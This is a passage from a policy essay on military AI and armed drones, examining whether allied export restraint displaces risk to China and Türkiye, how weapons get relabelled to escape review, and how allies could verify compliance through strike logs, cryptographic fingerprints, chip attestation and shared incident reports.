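Across these cases, no government has publicly identified a weapon or targeting system that it stopped, delayed or redesigned because of a shared principle. Such changes may have happened without being made public. If a Pentagon lawyer made a Replicator contractor limit the area its drone could search, for example, the change would be classified, because an enemy who knew the limit could stay just outside it. Technical failures are more likely to become public, because disappointed companies and politicians have a motive to complain to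 journalists.

Breaches stay hidden in much the same way. We know about Lavender because six officers talked, and about Minab because the dead were children in a school. A truck driver killed by mistake in a drone strike near the front might never appear in any report, and neither might a target that an analyst rejected after 20 minutes of checking. The public evidence probably includes too little about both ordinary mistakes and ordinary restraint, and we can't tell which is more common.

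Hegseth's memo may inadvertently produce some of the missing evidence. If officials obey it, a Pentagon task force will soon have a list of every time someone delayed or refused a counter-drone weapon. The Pentagon could publish the number of refusals made on legal grounds without naming any system.

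## When allies restrain themselves, does the risk fall or move?

A published list of refusals might show that a legal rule had stopped a weapon, but not that anyone was safer, because a buyer who can't get a weapon from one country may get a worse one from another. The closest thing to a natural experiment on this came when the United States sold armed drones to almost nobody for most of the 2010s, and researchers counted what other countries bought instead. Pilots on the ground flew most of these drones, so the case is evidence about restraint in general and only slightly about rules on autonomy.

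### Armed drones and the missile rules

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement that the United States and six other countries set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It now has 35 members, including Türkiye but not China. Its strictest class, Category I, includes any drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*, 2025). Members should apply "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these drones, and may not export factories for them. They have more freedom to export Category II items, which include drones that can fly as far but carry less.

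The founders put drones in a missile agreement because in 1987 most drones either flew one way or had a short range. The American Reaper can fly for many hours and return to base, but it still fell into Category I. According to the British defence think tank RUSI, Washington also refused sales because it wanted to preserve Israel's military advantage and keep drones away from governments that might use them against protesters.

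China promised in 1992 to follow the MTCR guidelines and says the drones it exports fall just below Category I. It also places fewer conditions on how buyers use them.

*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) reports that only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and that another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. According to the full article, reprinted by Al Majalla, 11 of the 18 bought them from China, and nine of those 11 were not democracies at the time. The United States exported armed drones only to France in those years.

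Türkiye then overtook China. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) records 69 sales of armed drones by China, Türkiye and the United States between 2018 and September 2023. Türkiye made about 45 of them, China 18 and the United States six. These are not shares of the world market, since Israel and Iran also export military drones.

| When | American rule | What happened in the market |
|---|---|---|
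| 2011–2019 | Tight limits, slightly looser from 2018 | 18 countries obtain armed drones; Chinese drone sales peak in 2014 |
| July 2020 | Washington moves some large drones slower than 800 km/h to Category II | Azerbaijan uses Turkish drones in its war with Armenia that autumn |
| 2021 | No major change | Türkiye is now the largest supplier of military drones |
| September 2025 | Washington reviews drone exports as it does fighter aircraft | The Turkish company Baykar reports record exports for the year |

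### Did the limits cause the shift?

Iraq bought at least four Chinese Rainbow drones in 2015 after it could not complete a deal for American Predators, according to the South China Morning Post's *China fills gap left by US in Middle East military drone market*. Its air force reported using them for more than 260 strikes against Islamic State. The United Arab Emirates also turned to China after failing to get Predators. China offered to help Saudi Arabia and others make their own drones, so the shift to Chinese suppliers may also have spread the ability to build them.

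*Who's prone to drone?* (2022), a statistical study by the same three researchers, found that a country's type of government had no significant effect on whether it obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2010. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely to get them, which the study attributes to China's arrival as a seller. This is good evidence that Chinese supply mattered, but weaker evidence that American refusals created it. The MTCR had been in force since 1987, so it cannot by itself explain a change that began in 2011, and Chinese companies also had to learn to build decent armed drones before they could sell them.

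The limits seem to have worked fairly well before most of the Chinese sales, when the countries that restrained themselves controlled most of the supply. Lawfare's *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones*, written in that period, said that only Israel, China and perhaps Iran had built advanced armed drones of their own. France and Italy could not build them and had to settle for unarmed Reapers.

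Price is the main rival explanation. Crisis Group's *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports* (2024) puts the Turkish TB2 at about $5 million and the Reaper at about $20 million. A government that expects to lose some drones in battle may prefer the TB2 even if Washington would sell it a Reaper. Türkiye also sells to NATO members in Europe, and an American refusal is less likely to explain their purchases. The TB2 falls below Category I, so the missile rules did not stop an American company from making a cheap competitor.

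If the limits had been the main cause, relaxing them should have brought some buyers back. CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones after the 2020 change, while Turkish sales grew. This is weak evidence, because Washington approved so few sales that buyers had little chance to return. The 2025 change may provide a better test. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that it could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI* reports $12 billion in signed deals for a newer model in the Reaper family. But Baykar (2026) says it exported a company record of $2.2 billion in 2025. So far American sales appear to have added to Turkish sales without replacing them, although most of 2025 had passed before the new rule.

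The limits therefore probably caused part of China's early export growth, especially in the Middle East. Most of Türkiye's later boom coincided with the limits but was due more to low prices, quick delivery and publicity from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Displacement to other exporters is still the best-supported of the routes, because the record includes named buyers, the deals that failed and the weapons they bought instead.

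### When allies refuse an ally

American limits on drone sales encouraged Türkiye, a NATO member, to become a supplier of drones itself. Türkiye had bought American surveillance drones in the 1990s and wanted armed ones, but the United States would not sell them. According to RealClearWorld's *Turkey and the Narrative Around Drones* (2021), the refusal turned a small domestic programme into a focus of the country's arms development.

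After Türkiye's 2019 operation in northern Syria, several NATO allies limited arms exports to it. In 2020 Canada stopped supplying targeting sensors for the TB2 drone because Azerbaijan had used the drone against Armenia. The Turkish company Aselsan has since helped to equip TB2s with optics, so Canada gave up its influence over the drone and Türkiye kept making it. Crisis Group thinks each round of sanctions "appears to have invigorated domestic production". But these sanctions sped up an industry that already existed. Baykar, the TB2's maker, began work on drones in 2000, and the government offered large contracts to private companies in 2004, partly because of its war with Kurdish militants.

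Türkiye now sells arms to governments that its allies tend to avoid, including Mali, Burkina Faso and Ethiopia. It belongs to NATO and endorsed the Pathways to Action, but neither commitment can block a sale. The Arms Trade Treaty requires its members to assess the risk of an export, but as of December 2023, Türkiye and the United States were the only NATO members outside it, according to Crisis Group.

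Allied pressure has had some effect. In 2022 journalists reported that Ethiopian forces had used Turkish drones against civilians in the Tigray war. Both governments denied this. A Turkish official told Crisis Group that Türkiye briefly suspended exports to Ethiopia after American criticism. Turkish officials also say they review each sale and their contracts prohibit attacks on civilians, but some Western experts told Crisis Group that Türkiye sells with almost no conditions.

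The evidence that one ally's restraint moves the risk to a less strict ally is moderately strong for exports but weaker for joint operations. Some of the Belgrade bridges that France objected to bombing in 1999 survived the war, so a stricter ally's objection does not always lead another ally to strike the target.

### Other companies, other wars

A company that refuses military work can usually expect a competitor to take it. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Palantir and others continued the work, and Maven grew into the targeting system that American and NATO staff use today. In 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon also found other suppliers after its dispute with Anthropic.

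A company that refuses military work is harder to replace when few others can do it. Textron was the last American maker of cluster munitions, so no other company in the country was ready to take its place when it stopped in 2016. Several American companies can supply advanced AI models, so a single refusal has less effect. I expect that military AI work refused by one company will often go to another, but the evidence is limited to a few prominent cases, and they don't show whether the replacements were less careful.

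It is harder to show that development has moved to battlefields with fewer rules. Wars have clearly helped manufacturers improve their products faster. Baykar's TB2 drones had flown more than 750,000 hours by the end of 2023, and a Turkish industry representative told Crisis Group that feedback from each new setting is "critical" for research and development. An army can then buy a weapon that was refined under conditions its own lawyers might never have approved. But companies mostly went to Libya or Ukraine because there was a war and a customer. There is no public example of a firm moving its tests there because an ally's rules prevented them at home, so present evidence that restraint shifts development this way is weak.

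### The same weapon under a different name

A government can also keep the weapon and change its legal category. US export rules at first treated the Reaper drone much like a missile. In 2020 Washington moved it to a looser category because it flies slower than 800 kilometres an hour, and since 2025 officials have reviewed its export as they would a fighter aircraft's. The 2018 policy had made a smaller change, reclassifying drones with laser target designators as unarmed, as Horowitz and Schwartz noted at the time. These drones can mark a target for another aircraft's bomb.

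Some relabelling is arguably a correction, since a Reaper resembles an aircraft more than a missile. But the missile label now fits other drones better than it used to. SIPRI (2026) says that improvements in guidance and propulsion are making one-way attack drones more like short-range missiles. It also notes that no binding agreement deals specifically with armed drones, and that the MTCR covers only part of the problem.

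Labels matter even more for autonomy, because software can change what a weapon does without affecting how it looks. In the 2026 Just Security article on the Pentagon's definitions, Noah Tan points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The Altius appears to be one of them. Tan adds that contractors will describe a product in whatever terms win the contract.

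Directive 3000.09 leaves room for this by letting a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group". The directive's examples are a particular tank formation, flight of aircraft or group of ships, so "any armoured vehicle" probably would not qualify. Tan notes that the Pentagon has not said how narrowly an operator must define the group. An official who wanted to avoid the senior review could define a large group, such as every vehicle in a brigade, and send a drone to find them one at a time.

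Autonomy can also move out of the weapon and into the software that plans its use. Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would plan, test and carry out actions alongside human staff. If an agent chose the target, planned the route and assigned a simple guided munition, the munition would still look semi-autonomous. Depending on what the staff approved, most of the judgment could lie in planning software that the directive doesn't cover.

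Relabelling to escape export limits is well documented because governments announced it. Militaries could clearly relabel autonomous weapons to avoid a review too, but there is no public case of one doing so. Requiring an operator's consent can be a valuable safeguard when the operator has time to check the target. It protects people much less if approval takes 20 seconds, as Israeli officers described in Gaza.

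### Do Russia and China respond to allied restraint?

Governments often worry most that Russia or China will take allied restraint as an opportunity to field a weapon it would otherwise have delayed. Of the ways the risk could move, this one has the least evidence behind it. No known Russian or Chinese autonomous weapons programme began that way. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly operate where jamming has cut the radio link, and the jamming in Ukraine is reason enough to build it.

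There is better evidence that states react to the weapons their opponents use. SIPRI describes a parallel arms race in defences against drones. After Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb damaged Russian aircraft at their bases, Russia dispersed its strategic bombers and reorganised much of its military logistics.

RUSI's researchers interviewed Chinese specialists in Beijing in July 2018 and learned that some people in China believed the United States restricted drone exports to protect its own dominance. Trump had loosened the American rules that April, but arms control experts said this posed no challenge to Chinese sales, because Beijing did not sell only to allies. Chinese sellers had readily taken advantage of the American restrictions, but these experts did not expect Beijing to pull back when the restrictions eased. The interviews were few and concerned exports, so they provide little evidence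 about the weapons China builds for itself.

Biological weapons offer a discouraging precedent. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, but in the 1970s the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own, despite joining the treaty that banned such weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, later wrote that his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement. If so, they expanded because they thought the Americans were still competing, so American restraint didn't displace the risk. Restraint also can't persuade a rival to hold back if the rival doesn't believe it is real.

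Restraint could weaken the allies militarily even if Russia built nothing new. If they gave up a useful drone, the drones Russia already has would become relatively more effective. This is a serious objection to one-sided restraint.

### What a real reduction would look like

Counting weapons is a poor way to measure danger. Restraint could reduce accidents, civilian deaths or the risk of escalation, or slow the spread of weapons, and it may achieve one of these without another.

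Reducing accidents means reducing the number of attacks on the wrong object per thousand missions. Reducing civilian harm is a broader goal, because a drone that works perfectly can still kill civilians when the intelligence is wrong or the commander doesn't care. In December 2023 a Nigerian military drone killed at least 85 people at a religious gathering after a false tip that they were preparing a terrorist attack, and a better target recogniser would not have prevented those deaths. Any measure of civilian harm also has to include the harm from whatever armed forces use instead of drones, such as artillery.

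Slower spread would show up as fewer new owners each year, or as a longer delay before armed groups get the weapons. Slowing the spread is valuable mainly if the new owners would have caused harm. Armed drone programmes in 18 countries were associated with significant reductions in terrorism (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2022, *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*). The study measured terrorism, so it can't show whether the drones also killed many bystanders.

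The evidence on whether drones make escalation more likely is mixed. In war games, military decision-makers were less inclined to respond aggressively when an enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. In 2019 Trump called off strikes on Iran after it destroyed a $130 million American surveillance drone, saying the strikes would not be proportionate. But Crisis Group warns that drones make air attacks cheaper and spare the attacker's troops, so leaders may start fights they would otherwise avoid. Drones could therefore make each incident less dangerous but incidents more frequent.

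A simple calculation shows how displacement can cancel a cut. Suppose an allied state has 10,000 autonomous drones and cuts them by 20%, to 8,000. On average, every 1,000 of its drones cause two wrongful strikes a year, so the cut prevents four. A second state has 5,000 drones and buys more because of the ally's decision. The number of extra drones that would bring the four strikes back is

extra drones = drones cut × (ally's rate of wrongful strikes ÷ second state's rate).

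| Second state's wrongful strikes per 1,000 drones | Extra drones that cancel the cut | Increase in its fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 80% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 40% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 8 | 500 | 10% |

If the second state is as careful as the ally, its fleet has to grow by 40% to cancel the benefit of the ally's restraint. If it is four times as careless, growth of 10% is enough. Only purchases caused by the ally's restraint should count toward this growth.

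The same reasoning applies to Iraq. If Iraq bought one Chinese drone for each Predator that Washington refused to sell it, the refusal reduced harm only if the Chinese drones were safer in Iraqi hands. That seems unlikely, since analysts told Crisis Group that Chinese models were less precise, and an American sale would have come with legal conditions. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* goes further, arguing that spreading American drones and missiles to chosen partners is "part of the solution". This could be right when the buyer would certainly get a drone elsewhere, but it is wrong when the buyer would otherwise go without, because even a well-made drone adds some risk.

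The ally in the example could also prevent four wrongful strikes by keeping all 10,000 drones and adding a safeguard that lowers its error rate from 2 per 1,000 to 1.6. That would leave less of a gap for a competitor to fill, provided the safeguard didn't make the drones much less useful. If the second state's error rate was 4 per 1,000, helping it cut that rate by a fifth would prevent four more wrongful strikes. A government would need to know the actual error rates to choose between these policies, and armed forces don't publish them.

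## Can anyone check that the rules are kept?

Even if a government published its drones' error rates, outsiders would have to take its word for them. They would also struggle to check a promise that a person approves each attack, because an inspector could stand beside a drone without learning how it chooses its targets.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Experts told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). No instrument can do this for a drone like the Altius, because its consent setting changes neither its shape nor its weight. Methods for reading a neural network's inner workings might eventually help, but Fujimoto and Benz consider them too immature to produce evidence that all experts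 would accept.

A software update could also make an inspection worthless within hours. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), which draws on the same missile treaty, points out that it is hard to be sure military equipment is still running the same model. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That software may run at a headquarters rather than on the drone, in which case inspecting the drone would not reveal it.

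The code and test data are usually secret too, for the same reason as parts of the legal reviews.

### Parliaments, allies and rivals

How much secrecy matters depends on who is checking. A parliament and its auditors want to know whether the ministry followed its own rules. They can demand documents and read them behind closed doors, so no secrets have to leave the country, but they usually lack engineers who can judge a test report. An ally wants to know whether it can lawfully use the weapon or fight beside it, and needs to see how the weapon fails. A rival wants to know whether the other side has secretly kept a weapon it promised to give up, so it can't rely on any record the other side could have forged. Satellites are little help with this, since *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) finds that they can detect large AI facilities but are poorly suited to finding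 violations in software.

Weapons agreements often include no way to check that states comply. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) sorted 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight, from strongest to weakest: independent inspectors check what states say, states report on themselves, states only consult one another, and no oversight. Nearly 40% of the treaties had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

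The allies' promises on military AI would rank low on this scale. NATO's bodies assess themselves, which roughly matches the second level, but its members report nothing. The Political Declaration was at the third level until its meetings stopped.

Several methods could improve on this:

| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss | Who would disclose what | Does it exist in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
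| Shared test ranges and data | Errors in the conditions tested | Later updates and deliberate misuse | The owner lends the weapon; allies pool images and failures | National facilities and some joint trials |
| Common certification | Careless development | A bad weapon from a careful developer | The developer opens its records to a certifier | NATO began work on a standard in 2023 |
| Strike logs | Missing approvals | Whether the approver understood the target | The state that launched the strike opens its records | Technically available; no known duty to share them with allies |
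| Incident reports | Faults that several allies encounter | Mistakes that nobody notices or admits | Each user reports its own mistakes | For aircraft and missile accidents |
| Procurement clauses | Failure to meet a stated requirement | Anything the contract leaves out | The supplier gives buyers test results and access to software | Available to any buyer, but use varies |
| Cryptographic and hardware checks | Altered records or unapproved software | Faults in approved software | The owner shares digital fingerprints and can keep the contents secret | The components exist, but not a version that would resist a hostile state |

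### Tests and certificates

Britain has one facility that allies could build on. In November 2025 its Defence AI Centre launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena, according to Goussac and Boulanin (2026) in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*. It tests different AI models against the same military benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. If Britain opened it to allies, a small country could learn how its tank-recognition model compared with others without Britain handing over the test images. Goussac and Boulanin stress that buyers need independent tests like this rather than relying on a supplier's assurances.

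The United States may soon produce much more evidence of this kind. NSPM-11 requires testing, and the White House also ordered exchanges of data and models among agencies and, if money is available, a plan for an AI test range. Officials had until 3 October to submit standard testing methods for review, with publication to follow "where appropriate".

None of these provisions gives allies access. The memorandum's only clause on allies concerns American findings about foreign AI, so a European ministry might see the Pentagon's test method but not the results for a particular drone. A ministry that owned the same drone could still use the method to run the test itself.

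NATO planned a certification standard that would assess the developer more than the weapon. NATO's review board met on 7 February 2023 to start writing the standard, which was due by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). The standard was meant to help companies and institutions show that new AI projects complied with international law and NATO's values, and it would include quality controls. It is unclear whether the board finished it. A later NATO presentation doesn't mention the standard in its list of the alliance's milestones in new technology up to 2024, but most of the items are broad strategies, so the omission is only weak evidence that the standard was never finished.

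Even a finished standard would not replace test results, because a company could document every step of its work and still produce a drone that attacks ambulances in the snow.

### A log that nobody can rewrite

A useful strike log would record who approved the attack, what they saw and for how long, which software version was running and its confidence level. Australia already requires some of the necessary paperwork. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, its defence policy requires an identifiable officer to be accountable for each AI-enabled function and every delegation of that officer's authority to be documented.

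Such records matter in cases like the school strike in Minab, where a log could settle whether AI had any role. Press reports of the American inquiry left that question open, but Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that found the likely cause was that Maven had processed outdated data.

*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, compares audit logs to the black box on an aircraft. But a one-way attack drone usually destroys its recorder, and jamming can stop it from transmitting data from its final seconds. The most complete records will often be on the ground, controlled by the army whose conduct is being checked.

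Cryptography can make those records harder to change afterwards:

1. After a mission, the army combines the log with a long random number and runs both through a *hash function*, a calculation that produces a short digital fingerprint. Changing one letter of the log would produce a completely different fingerprint.
2. The army sends only the fingerprint to an ally, which cannot work out the log from it.
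3. If there is a dispute, the army hands over the log and the random number. The ally repeats the calculation and checks that the fingerprints match.

The idea predates most military AI. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that the physicist Richard Garwin proposed using it in 1990 to declare and verify NATO and Soviet forces in Europe.

An ally could also use the fingerprints for spot checks. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, and the logs of 20 of them show no approval. If the ally chooses 150 logs at random and asks to see them, it has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 20, while the other 850 logs stay secret. The army can't add an approval after learning which logs the ally has chosen, but it could have recorded a false approval at the time of the strike or left a strike out of the logs. Comparing the number of logs with the number of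 munitions used would help expose missing strikes, though the ally would need reliable stock records.

Like the log, the method also can't show whether a decision was made well. If an officer approved a target after looking at it for 20 seconds, a perfect log would record that, but somebody would still have to decide whether 20 seconds was long enough.

### When one ally finds a fault

Allies that pool their incident reports can find a pattern that no single country would notice. Suppose a target-recognition system mistakes a drilling rig for a rocket launcher once in every 100 flights, and five allies each make 100 flights. Each would expect to see the error about once and might dismiss it as a fluke. In their pooled reports, they would expect to find about five cases.

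NATO has long had agreements on exchanging safety information about aircraft and missiles and on investigating accidents. Allies could extend these to mistakes by targeting software, including software that isn't part of a weapon. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), which covers AI in general, offers a sensible format. A first report would contain what people can reasonably know at that stage and mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and follow-up reports would fill in the rest. An army could then warn its allies about a faulty update within a day instead of waiting months for a full inquiry.

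A joint contract could make some of these warnings automatic by requiring the manufacturer to tell every buyer about a serious fault that any one of them discovers. The warning would then not depend on an embarrassed defence ministry, although the manufacturer would also have a reputation to protect.

Goussac and Boulanin recommend that governments publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documents and testing procedures. They find that governments changing how they buy military AI are now working this out separately. In *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, Arguello proposes five questions for governments to ask before signing a military AI contract and warns that importing the product may also make them dependent.

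The Pentagon may not check even its own contracts in the way its principles suggest. In 2022 the department called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and what happens when a system can't be used ethically. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined how the department's rules for buying software would handle a hypothetical targeting program. The program's manager had to follow the responsible AI policy, but the rules included no fixed check, before the execution phase began, that meaningful human oversight was technically possible. A contract could add this check by requiring the supplier to demonstrate that an operator can understand and reject a target in the time available.

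### Could the chip provide proof?

A chip can also help show which software a weapon is running. In *remote attestation*, the manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that the software carries a valid signature, then sends a signed statement of what it has loaded. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H100, a chip for data centres, already has these functions. If a drone's chip had them too, an ally could confirm that the drone was running version 14, which both countries had tested, and not version 15, although this would not reveal a fault in version 14.

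The same paper finds that today's commercial attestation falls well short of what is needed against a state with physical access to the chip. This matters less between allies, who may worry more about an unannounced update than about forgery. Rivals would have to worry about both. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that similar devices might work on drones. But a device that only verifies has a serious weakness, because a government could stop the verification and break its promise at any moment, such as on the first day of a war.

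Cryptographers can also prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model, but the process is slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an experiment that took 803 seconds to prove one calculation by a language model with 13 billion parameters. A drone's image recogniser is usually much smaller, so its proof should take less time, and an investigator could wait until after the strike to get it. But the proof would show only that the approved model produced the answer, even if that model had mistaken a bus for a tank. It would not show that the model was accurate.

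Much of this research is about limiting very powerful AI, which needs large data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions autonomous weapons only as another possible subject for an agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) studies ways to track specialised AI chips, but leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors. A cheap drone may need nothing more powerful, so a system that tracked every advanced AI chip could miss it.

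### The wrong tanker

Suppose Belgium and the Netherlands jointly buy a strike drone from a German company, and the drone uses recognition software from an American company. A Belgian surveillance aircraft reports a military fuel truck. A Dutch crew launches the drone, and an officer approves the target on a screen. Jamming then cuts the crew's link to the drone, and 15 seconds later the drone destroys a milk tanker.

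The officer may have approved the wrong vehicle. The Belgian report may have been out of date, or the software may have switched to another vehicle after the link failed. To find out, an investigator would need records from several countries:

| Record | What it would help to establish | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance image, with its time and place | Whether there was a fuel truck | Belgium |
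| Mission settings | Which area, targets and confidence level the crew chose | Netherlands |
| Approval log and the image on the screen | Which vehicle the officer chose, and after how long | Netherlands |
| Video received before the link failed | Whether the milk tanker was already nearby | Netherlands |
| Software version on that drone | Whether both buyers had approved it | Netherlands, with manufacturing records in Germany |
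| Change log and a copy of that version | Whether a recent update caused the error | American company |
| Test results, including failures | Whether anyone knew that the software confused tankers | American and German companies, and the buyers if the contract requires it |
| Legal reviews | Whether the mission met each country's conditions | Belgium and the Netherlands, separately |
| Wreckage and witness accounts | What the drone hit | Whoever controls the area, possibly the enemy |

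*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which is about civilian systems, recommends that investigators get the exact model version, its change log and enough detail about its settings to reconstruct what happened. In this case, they could run the same version of the software on the Dutch video and see which vehicle it followed. The video of the last 15 seconds never arrived, so they could not replay that part, but they could test the software on similar scenes.

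An investigator who saw only the Dutch records might blame the officer for looking at the screen for just four seconds. An investigator who also had the American change log might find that an update the previous week had made the software search more widely whenever it lost a target. Either government could be partly responsible too, for example if its reviewers had approved the update without testing it.

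The weakest point is access to the American records. The American government could classify the test results or refuse to let the company export them. The buyers could reduce this risk by requiring the company to deposit a copy of every version, with its test results, in Belgium or the Netherlands before the drone enters service. The purchase would then depend on American export approval, and the buyers could still withdraw if it were refused.

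### Would allies expose one another?

Allies can check far more than rivals can. They already share classified information, train together and post officers to the same headquarters. Two countries that own the same drone can each test their own copy without permission. Neither Russia nor NATO would let the other's engineers inspect its drones, such as Russia's V2U.

Allies have less reason than adversaries to look for violations. Wan and colleagues found that the most durable verification systems arose between adversaries for whom undetected cheating could be disastrous and who had no other way to discover it. Belgium, for example, does not expect a Dutch drone attack. If it accused the Dutch army of careless strikes, it might lose access to Dutch intelligence and embarrass its own government, which bought the same weapon.

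An ally's lawyers might also advise it not to ask questions, because under the law of state responsibility its liability for assisting unlawful strikes depends partly on what it knows. A right to inspect may therefore achieve little if governments have to choose to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request "challenge inspections" of one another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a finding that none has ever taken place.

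Allies will probably tell each other about technical faults more readily than about misconduct. If Dutch drones misidentify milk tankers as fuel trucks, Belgium needs to know before its own crews make the same mistake. Belgium gains much less from revealing that a Dutch officer approves targets without looking at them. Automatic reports and random checks of logs would help, because nobody would have to make an accusation. Auditors, who have less to lose from a quarrel between defence ministries, could also compare the two countries' files if they had permission to share classified papers across the border.

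None of this would do much to reassure China or Russia, which have no reason to trust one NATO member's account of another. Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for formal arms control on AI, and point to *confidence-building measures*, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Rivals could, for example, notify one another of large drone exercises or set up a hotline for accidents. But *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, notes that states are reluctant to reveal the full extent of their military capabilities. A hotline requires much less disclosure than a code inspection, and it could prevent a malfunctioning drone from starting a battle even if neither side knew how the other's software worked.
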